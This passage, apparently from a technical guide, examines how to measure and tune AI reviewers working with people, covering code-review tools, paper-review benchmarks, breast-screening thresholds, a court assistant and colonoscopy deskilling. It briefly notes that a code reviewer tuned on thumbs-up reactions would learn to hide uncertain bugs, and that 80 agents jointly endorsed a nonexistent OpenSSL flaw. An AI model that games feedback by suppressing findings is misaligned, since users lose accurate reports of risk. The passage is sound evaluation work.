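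Google's Gemini Code Assist scores very differently on different measures. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports that developers resolved 31% of the tool's comments before completing a change. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, had AI judges rate its comments on a different set of changes, and the judges found 78% useful on average. But the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs in that set, so a company that measured only usefulness would overestimate how well it reviews code.

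Zhao works for Cursor, which sells a competing reviewer called Bugbot. Cursor ranks Bugbot first in the same comparison, with 78% of its comments resolved. Zhao treats unresolved comments as false positives, but the figures for Gemini Code Assist suggest that code authors also leave useful comments unresolved. Alternatively, the AI judges may have been too generous, or the tool may have changed between the two tests.

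Clicks can also mislead in the other direction. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, released a tool that comments on research papers and let users mark comments as resolved. Users marked 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked as resolved, probably because some used the button to dismiss bad comments.

Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it, and the announcement gives no figure for recall. Anthropic also tunes the tool using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Tuning on reactions alone would favor a tool that doesn't report uncertain bugs, because a missed bug gets no thumbs-down.

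### Asking for the bugs that the model missed

Measuring recall requires code with known bugs. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 bugs in open-source Python programs back to the pull requests that introduced them. They then had AI models review those pull requests, either in a single pass or with a further step in which the model criticised its own review and looked for bugs it had missed. They published one set of results in March 2026 and another, from a revised version of the test, in November.

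| Model and date of results | Known bugs found, single pass and with self-review | Useful comments, single pass and with self-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March | 27%, 33% | 84%, 66% |
| GPT-5.2, November | 29%, 33% | 86%, 90% |
| GPT-5-mini, March | 18%, 28% | 74%, 48% |
| GPT-5-mini, November | 23%, 34% | 69%, 73% |

In March, self-review increased the number of bugs found but lowered the share of comments that were useful. In November, it raised both. The switch from one AI judge to an average of three does not explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge in March, also rated GPT-5.2's comments as more useful with self-review in November (90%, against 82% without it). Pereira and colleagues do not explain the change. Asking a model for missed bugs seems to raise recall, but its effect on precision may depend on details such as the wording of the instructions,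 so developers need to measure it for their own tool.

Ratings of usefulness are unreliable. For the same GPT-5-mini comments from a single pass, one judge rated 96% useful and another 37%, though the shares of known bugs they counted as found differed by only three percentage points. Human experts also disagreed. When three expert developers classified 60 comments as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion or being noise, pairs of them agreed on only 48% to 75%. Comparing two settings with the same judge is therefore safer than relying on either setting's rating alone.

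The best systems in this test found only about a third of the known bugs. They did better on serious bugs, and GPT-5.2 with self-review found 46% of those labelled high-severity. The researchers' two kinds of reviewer could not run code or look beyond the change, and GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, so newer models that can do both may find considerably more. In another test, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Codex and Claude Code found about 40% of the issues. With recall this low, programmers cannot treat a review without comments as evidence that a change is safe.

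### How many comments to make

Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar question for research papers. They inserted errors into published papers, such as flipped signs in equations, false claims and faulty reasoning, and counted how many each tool found. Their strongest combination was GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper passage by passage. It found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt.

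Two tools that report only the five to ten most important problems found far fewer errors. A commercial product had a recall of 26.5%, and a tool called coarse reached 20.7% with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while OpenAIReview reached 55.8% with the same model. Nguyen and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the short lists. List length can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek found 31% of the errors in response to a single request, more than either tool, and such requests produced fewer than four comments each on another set of papers.

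This test did not measure precision, since a comment on an unaltered passage may have identified a real error in the original paper. Votes from users of the tool's public version give some idea of precision. Users voted on only 690 of 27,587 comments and liked 59% of those, which may not represent the rest. An AI model sorted the 283 disliked comments by likely reason and classed 39% as false alarms, 17% as nitpicks and 15% as unreasonable requests for detail. It judged another 22% to be correct points that the author had dismissed.

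*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) measured precision and recall on 20 computer architecture papers that humans had already reviewed. AI reviewers with different instructions each wrote five to ten comments per paper. The study counted a comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer had made it, so some false alarms may have been real problems that the humans missed.

| AI reviewers | Share of human concerns found | Comments per paper | False alarms per paper |
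|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 38 | 9 |
| 10 | 85% | 94 | 29 |

The additional reviewers contributed 56 comments per paper, of which 20 (36%) were false alarms, compared with 24% of the comments from four reviewers. The decision to add reviewers should depend on the additional comments, just as the choice of a threshold should depend on the least certain flags.

An author does not have to read all 94 comments. Wu's program merged similar ones into an average of 29 groups per paper and ranked the groups by how many AI reviewers had raised the point and how serious they thought it was. The top ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns that the AI had found, twice as many as ten groups chosen at random. A ranking like this lets the developer aim for high recall while each author decides how many groups to read.

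### Repeated passes and checks

Running the review several times and counting how often each problem comes up can also give something like a score. According to a company blog post quoted in the forum thread *Bug bot efficiency*, Cursor's Bugbot originally reviewed each change eight times, with the changed code in a different order each time. It dropped bugs that came up only once and passed the rest to another model that looked for false alarms.

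The number of passes that must report a bug then acts as a threshold. Suppose the passes err independently, and each has a 40% chance of finding a particular real bug and a 5% chance of making a particular false claim.

| Passes that must agree, out of eight | Chance of reporting the real bug | Chance of reporting the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 34% |
| 2 | 89% | 6% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.04% |

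Requiring two reports of a bug removes most of the false claims and barely lowers recall, while requiring four loses more than half of the real bugs. Real passes by one model will do worse because they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas different models share fewer mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83.3% of the inserted errors, almost 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone, but combining all their comments would also include all their false alarms.

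A checking step reduces false alarms but can discard real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as filters for the warnings of conventional bug-finding software at a company. The best filter was right about 93–94% of the time, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to review some of the warnings. A filter also can't find bugs that the original software missed.

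Checking also takes time and money. Anthropic's code reviewer runs several agents in parallel to find and verify bugs, then ranks the results by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, which is cheap for a change that could bring down a service but may be too much for a small correction. The company adjusts the number of agents to the size of the change.

Agreement among models can fail completely as a check. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some told to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed they were wrong. When a reported bug can be reproduced by running the code, a test is therefore better evidence than more votes, and it saves the programmer some of the checking.

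## Testing whether the pair beats either alone

Formulas and separate measurements can only predict how a reviewer and a model will do together. A direct test of complementarity needs at least four sets of results:

- people working alone
- the model alone, at the threshold that is best when nobody reviews its flags
- people with the model at one setting, such as high precision
- people with the model at another setting, such as high recall

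To test the model alone, the developer should use a separate threshold. A high-recall threshold leaves false alarms for a reviewer to remove, so without the reviewer the model looks poor and almost any pair will seem to beat it. The developer should choose the thresholds on cases not used in the test, or the model will look better than it is.

All four sets of results should come from the same cases. The developer can assign reviewers to the groups at random, or have the same reviewers judge the cases more than once with a break in between, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray study did. The blood-vessel experiment came close to this design but had only 58 volunteers. The MASAI trial had no group where the AI decided alone.

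The developer should also choose the main outcome measure in advance. Five measures and two settings allow ten comparisons between the pair and whichever of the reviewer or the AI does better alone. If there are no real differences and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

Small tests rarely show whether the pair beats either alone. If the pair and the model give different answers on 10% of cases, and the pair is three percentage points more accurate, the developer needs about 870 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference in recall, all 870 have to be positives, which at 1% prevalence means collecting about 87,000 ordinary cases.

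### Counting the cost of each error

Suppose a test set has 100 positives among 1,000 cases. As in earlier examples, a missed positive loses 100 minutes and a false alarm that survives review loses 20.

| | Positives caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Minutes lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 75 | 25 | 95.0% | 75% | 3,000 |
| Model alone | 95 | 40 | 95.5% | 81% | 1,300 |
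| Pair, high-precision setting | 86 | 10 | 97.6% | 88% | 1,600 |
| Pair, high-recall setting | 96 | 24 | 97.2% | 87% | 880 |

The high-precision pair has the best accuracy and F1, but it loses 300 more minutes than the model alone. It has 30 fewer false alarms, which saves 600 minutes, but nine more misses, which lose 900. The pair would beat the model only if a miss lost less than about 3.3 times as many minutes as a false alarm.

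The high-recall pair does best on errors, but reviewers' time also counts. If the model raises 180 flags at this setting and each takes two minutes to check, the total rises to 1,240 minutes, only 60 less than for the model alone. Reviewers also have to look through the other 820 cases. If they spend more than about four seconds on each, the model alone has the lower total.

### Better judgement or a different balance

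A pair can also score higher without anyone judging cases better. Suppose a reviewer working alone has 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and the AI's flags raise these to 80% and 17%. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy rises from 80% to 81.5%. But d′, the measure of discrimination used in the gauge experiment, is 1.8 both times, because the flags have only made the reviewer more willing to answer "positive". Discrimination would have improved, with a d′ of 2.1, if recall had risen to 80% while the false alarm rate stayed at 10%.

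The shift may still be useful if misses do serious harm. But the developer might get the same result by telling unaided reviewers to mark more of the doubtful cases, which costs much less than a model. Testing another group of reviewers with that instruction would show whether it works.

To compare a pair with the model in the same way, the developer can run the model at many thresholds and find its recall at the pair's false alarm rate. Suppose the model in the table catches 80 positives with eight false alarms at its high-precision setting. It could catch about 81 with ten false alarms by using that setting for some cases and its best threshold for the rest. The high-precision pair catches 86 with the same number of false alarms, so the reviewers improve discrimination. The pair's total error cost is still higher than the model's because the pair misses too many positives, given the cost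 assigned to each miss. A different setting may fix that.

### What the meta-analyses found

Most published comparisons are discouraging. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported results for people, the algorithm, and people assisted by it. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the human or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall depended strongly on the task and on whether the human or the AI was better at it.

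| Experiments | Pair minus the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as accepting or rejecting a flag. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, which is closer to writing a critique. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

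In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain of 0.22 was not significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of experiments. The comparison between the pair and whichever of the two did better alone uses only 54 of these experiments, and excluding outliers reduces the pair's shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but they call this comparison exploratory because those experiments may also differ in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers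 checked only small samples of that work.

The averages may be poor partly because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, pairs fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.31. When people received both, pairs exceeded it by 0.30, but this figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain enough that there may be no gain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

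Reviewers in a test should get about as much practice and feedback as they will have at work. In code review they may learn quickly whether a flag was right, but in cancer screening it can take years to learn that an unflagged case was positive.

None of these syntheses compares high-recall with high-precision settings. They are a good reason to doubt an untested claim of complementarity, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much a better threshold would help.

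### Following advice and judging it

A pair may fall short because neither the person nor the model can correct many of the other's errors, or because the person uses the model badly. Combining their answers by computer removes the second problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors' and AI systems' diagnoses were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors. People who receive a model's advice have to combine it with their own answer by judgement.

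*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person follows it on seven. If those are the seven correct recommendations, the person gets all ten cases right. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four correct ones, they get only four cases right. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% even though the person follows the AI equally often.

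For a person who can't tell good advice from bad, expected accuracy is

F × M + (1 − F) × (1 − M)

where F is the share of recommendations the person follows and M is the model's accuracy. With M at 70%, following 70% of the advice gives 58%, and following 90% gives 66%. An explanation that merely makes people more compliant would raise accuracy by eight points, and a report might credit it with improving their judgement. But accuracy can never exceed the model's own 70% this way. A person who overrules the model very often can't beat it either, even with good judgement. To beat a model that is right 90% of the time, a person has to follow more than 80% of its recommendations.

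For a system that flags, the developer can compare the share of correct flags that reviewers accept (K) with the share of false flags they accept (1 − J). If the two are equal, reviewers are in effect discarding flags at random. Raising the system's threshold would be a better way to discard flags because it removes the least certain ones first. The airport screeners could tell correct flags from false ones, but they accepted too few of the correct ones to find as many bombs as the software had flagged.

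Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a measurement of how much each problem costs. Reviewers first decide alone, then see the model's answer and decide again. The method compares their final result with two others:

- The baseline is the better result of always following the model or always keeping the first human answer.
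- The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the two answers in each case, using only the information available.

If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, no reviewer can add much. Otherwise, the gap between the benchmark and the reviewers' result consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

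For example, suppose a person and a model judge 100 images and agree on 70, of which they get 63 right. Of the 30 they disagree on, 18 are sharp and 12 are blurred. The model is right on 16 of the sharp images and four of the blurred ones, and the person is right on the rest. The model alone gets 83 right and the person alone 73, so the baseline is 83. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on the sharp images and the person on the blurred ones, getting 87 right.

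| Reviewer | Disagreements on which the reviewer follows the model | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 18 of 30 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the model on all sharp and half of the blurred images | 24 of 30 | 85 | 2 | 0 |
| Follows it equally often, but at random | 24 of 30 | 81 | 2 | 4 |
| Follows it at the ideal rate, but at random | 18 of 30 | 79 | 0 | 8 |

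The reviewer in the second row follows the model too often but still outperforms it, while the reviewer in the last row follows it exactly as often as an ideal reviewer would and performs worst. Training that changed only how often people follow the model could therefore lower performance, for instance by turning the third reviewer into the fourth.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In the first, on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have beaten it, so the experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In Bansal, Wu and colleagues' 2020 experiment with law-school admission questions, pairs beat both the person and the AI alone but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues estimated that nearly all the loss came from people following the AI on the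 wrong questions, whereas the original researchers had suspected that explanations made people trust it too much. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because an estimate fitted too closely to past data will overstate what anyone could have achieved. The method also needs people to answer before they see the AI's answer. In many jobs the flags are visible from the start, and asking for a first judgement would change the work and slow it down. Schoeffer and colleagues' approach doesn't need that first judgement, but it can't show whether a reviewer would have been right without the advice.

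### When shared information makes help harmful

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* explains the same two problems in terms of information. The gain from assistance is

value of the AI's new information − loss from misusing it

People can do worse with the AI than without it if they lose more by misusing its information than they gain from having it. An ideal reasoner would never misuse the information, so having more of it could not hurt.

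Information can be worth far more in combination than alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each recognise 70% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate. If only one has examined the patient, a positive verdict means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both have examined the patient and their errors are independent, two positive verdicts mean an 83% chance, which may be enough to justify treatment. If both relied on the same X-ray, the second verdict would add much less, and a doctor who treated it as independent confirmation would be overconfident.

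The paper models the effects of this kind of double counting. In the model, the person and the AI each average many small pieces of evidence about an unknown quantity. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how strong each source is but assumes the two don't overlap. The table applies the paper's formulas to a person whose own evidence is as informative as what was known beforehand, and gives the strength of the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's.

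| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 67% | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When less than half of the evidence is shared between the person and the AI, even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI does harm because it mostly repeats what the person already knows. In this example, when the overlap is more than 75%, the pair is never the best choice. Once the AI is strong enough, it should decide alone at every level of overlap, but only because the person keeps counting the shared evidence twice. Training people to allow for shared evidence would keep assistance worthwhile as the AI gets stronger, up to a later point.

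In the model, making the AI stronger with more evidence of the same kind leaves the overlap roughly unchanged. Giving the AI a new kind of data or training it to predict what people miss could reduce the overlap.

These cut-offs come from theory, and the paper leaves measuring the overlap to later work. They apply to estimates of a quantity where large errors are equally bad in either direction, so a developer can't use them to set a threshold for flags. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the model's probability too little weight rather than too much, so the cut-offs in the table don't apply there, although the split between new information and misuse still does.

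### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court to grant the claim by default. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 requests that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrected papers in 32%.

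The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the passages in the case file that support its answer. They tested it with 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group.

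With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and students spent 26% less time on each one. Both differences were statistically significant. In the next table, a defect is the positive case, so recall is the share of defective requests that students rejected.

| Type of defect | Defective requests | Recall, alone and assisted | True negative rate, alone and assisted | Accuracy, alone and assisted |
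|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out a judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 82%, 91% | 81%, 90% |
| Reduces the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 93%, 91% | 90%, 91% |
| Needs corrected papers | 44 | 86%, 89% | 69%, 82% | 73%, 83% |

For the first and third types, recall and the true negative rate both rose, so students did more than change how readily they rejected requests. But recall rose by only one request in each row, so the assistant mainly helped students reject fewer sound requests.

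For errors in the amount, the assistant barely changed students' accuracy, so a test that measured only accuracy would have found almost no benefit. Judging by the percentages, students made 19 mistakes with the assistant and 20 without it. But with it, they missed only one of the 18 defective requests instead of seven, while raising about five more false alarms. Their d′ score rose from about 1.8 to 2.9. Catching more defective requests matters to defendants, who would otherwise owe more than they should.

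Precision improved but stayed low. When assisted students rejected a request because of the date of the last payment, they were right 57% of the time, up from 41%. When they rejected one because of gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, they were right 21% of the time, up from 12%. A court would still need to check rejections before acting on them.

The evidence is weaker that students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone. They were more accurate on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, and the difference was not significant. On the seventh, errors in the amount, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and assisted students were right 91% of the time. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. The study therefore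 gives good evidence that the assistant helps people, but only a hint of complementarity. It tested one version of the assistant, so it can't show whether one that flagged more or fewer defects would have worked better.

The way the website handled its time limit may have favoured the assisted group. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which would lower the recall of slower, unaided students. But this would also raise those students' true negative rate, so it can't explain why assisted students rejected fewer sound requests.

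Court staff may respond differently from students because they have more experience, less time and, it seems, far less inclination to reject requests. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that ruled out a judgment. The assistant might therefore raise recall more in court than in the experiment, unless hurried staff accept its answers unchecked. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

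### Checking a claim of complementarity

A claim that people and an AI do better together is more convincing if the answer to most of these questions is yes:

- Did the researchers test the model alone, at a threshold suited to working alone?
- Did people, the model and the pair judge the same cases, with reviewers assigned at random?
- Did the researchers choose the main measure in advance, and does it reflect the costs of misses, false alarms and reviewers' time?
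- Did recall or the true negative rate improve without an equivalent loss in the other?
- Is the pair's lead over the better of the two larger than chance would explain, given the number of positives?
- Did reviewers accept correct advice more often than wrong advice?
- Were prevalence, time limits, practice and feedback similar to those at work?
- Did the correct answers come from a source independent of the people and the model in the test?

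## Keeping the setting right after deployment

A threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody adjusts it, because the cases, the model and the reviewers all change. Each of these changes shows up differently in the records.

| Change | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Positives become rarer | Precision falls | Fewer flags, and reviewers reject a larger share of them |
| Equipment or type of case changes | The same score means a different probability | The number of flags jumps, while unaided people mark about as many cases as before |
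| A new version replaces the model | Scores and errors both change | The two versions disagree on the same stored cases |
| Reviewers tire or accept flags too readily | More false alarms survive | Less time per flag, and reviewers accept planted false flags |
| Reviewers lose skill | They find fewer of the model's misses | Worse results on work without flags |

### When positives become rarer

If a model has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, its precision drops from about 67% to 27% when positives fall from 10% of cases to 2%. The last row of the next table shows a different fault with the same effect on precision.

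| | Flags per 10,000 cases | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| Positives fall to 2% of cases | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| False alarm rate rises to 27% instead | 3,330 | 900 | 27% |

Reviewers would reject about three quarters of the flags in each of the last two rows. But the number of flags halves in one row and more than doubles in the other, so a developer who tracks both the rejection rate and the number of flags can distinguish a change in the cases from a fault in the model.

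*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect by running one detector on three datasets. Its precision was 100% on the first, where every case was positive, 91% on the second, where 82% were positive, and 18.3% on the third, where only 10.5% were positive. The precision formula given earlier predicted 17.7% for the third dataset. The detector's false alarm rate was about 36% all along, but the first two datasets had too few negatives for this to show.

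According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), when prevalence changes, the system must be recalibrated, given a new decision rule and reassessed for performance. If only the mix of cases has changed, the developer can apply the earlier correction for prevalence, which here means dividing the odds of each score by 5.4. A threshold of 0.065 on the corrected probabilities then corresponds to about 0.27 on the old scores.

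### When the scores shift

New equipment can change scores even if the cases stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening to Google's AI at two London screening services. The researchers set the AI's thresholds on mammograms from around 2016, then ran it on new ones from November 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. The AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader called back 3.8% and 5.3%.

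After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, compared with 4.7% for the first reader at both. Only the service at 6.7% met the goal of staying within two percentage points of the first reader.

The AI still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so the problem was its threshold. Newer mammography machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the AI had called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

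Kelly and colleagues used the call-back rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. It gives a quick warning, but it doesn't show whether extra call-backs are false alarms or cancers. Matching the AI to human readers could also remove flags on the cancers that people miss. Measuring recall directly takes much longer. The researchers estimate they would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in a group of women to know the AI's recall to within five percentage points. The two services found 73 in about two months. At that detection rate, each group would need roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

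A service with several kinds of machine may need a separate threshold for each. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even then, radiologists would have had to discuss at least twice as many cases as they do now.

### When a new version arrives

An update can improve a model overall and still make its existing threshold unsuitable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The MASAI trial used the older version to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

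| Examinations with the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers detected at screening (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had called back (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |

Among cancers detected at screening, 58 gained the top score under the new version and 11 lost it, a net gain of 47. Among interval cancers, which the radiologists had not detected, 23 gained it and 24 lost it. A reviewer who had learned where the old version tended to fail would therefore bring some wrong habits to the new one.

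The last row of the table shows that the new version gave its top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had also wrongly suspected. Its false alarms may therefore be harder for radiologists to reject, so a developer can't reuse the old value of J, the share of false alarms that reviewers reject.

Before switching to a new model version, a developer can run both versions on the same recent, labelled cases, choose a new threshold based on how serious each kind of error is, and list the cases on which the versions disagree. Keeping the old threshold would be arbitrary because the scores come from a different model.

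### Counting the misses that nobody sees

Reviewers' decisions on flagged cases show how precision is changing, but not how many positives the AI failed to flag. To estimate that number, someone has to label a random sample of unflagged cases.

Suppose a model leaves 100,000 cases unflagged, and people label 300 of them and find no positives. If 1% of the unflagged cases were positive, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper 95% confidence limit on the share of unflagged cases that are positive is therefore about 1%, so as many as 1,000 misses could remain. If the model had correctly flagged 900 positives, its recall could be from 47% to 100%.

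A quick approximation for a sample of n cases without a single miss is

upper 95% limit = 3 / n

People would have to label about 3,000 cases and find no misses to show that at most 100 misses remain and that recall is at least 90%.

Very small samples show almost nothing. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) applied an AI system unchanged to 614 images from a new source. It sent 84% of them to radiologists and cleared only six as needing no biopsy. None of the six showed cancer, but the upper limit on the share that could be cancerous is 39%. (The 3 / n shortcut is too rough for a sample this small.)

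These limits also assume that the people labelling the sample recognise every positive. In the earlier comparison of 143 breast cancers, radiologists found only 45% of those that the AI missed. If labellers did no better and found no positives in 300 cases, there could still be up to about 2,200 misses instead of 1,000. Later diagnoses, a more accurate test or several independent labellers can reduce this problem.

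Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of labellers' time, because misses are more common there. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged cases score just below the threshold. Labellers check 1,000 of these and find 20 positives, which implies about 100 misses in that group. They also check 1,000 of the other 95,000 and find none, but there could still be up to 285 misses in that group. This second group contributes most of the uncertainty, and it is also where failures on an unfamiliar kind of case would be hidden. Developers should therefore sample from both groups.

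The sample should also record whether a reviewer had already found each positive. Positives that only the model missed help to estimate S, the share of the model's misses that reviewers find. The record also identifies the errors that do harm, which are the positives that both the model and the reviewer missed.

### Test cases and work without flags

Cases with known answers can show whether reviewers have changed. A developer can mix three kinds into ordinary work:

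- positives with a flag, to measure how many correct flags reviewers keep
- negatives with a flag, to measure how many false alarms they reject
- positives without a flag, to measure how many misses they find

Past cases are suitable for testing reviewers if reviewers can't recognise them, and the system has to remove these cases before anyone acts on the results. Comparing results by hour of the shift would also show whether tiredness affects reviewers' performance.

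A developer needs nearly 400 unflagged positives in each of the two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in S from 50% to 40%. A team that can collect only 50 a quarter should combine several quarters and not treat one poor result as proof of decline.

Having reviewers periodically work without AI flags measures their skill more directly, and good results with the flags are no substitute for this test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute alone than their assisted results suggested. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better in a board game with an AI's help tended to do worse without it.

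### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, AI software highlighted possible growths on some days and was switched off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards.

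The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the centres performed nearly twice as many of the examinations studied as before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven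 Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Chance may also have contributed. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If some of the high starting rates were partly luck, they would have dropped anyway.

On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the original 28.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients could explain lower rates both with and without the software, but so could a loss of skill that carried over into assisted work. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

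In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result of the study by Budzyń and colleagues as a shift of attention to other parts of the job. They say this shift becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend auditing work with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating.

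A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

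| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
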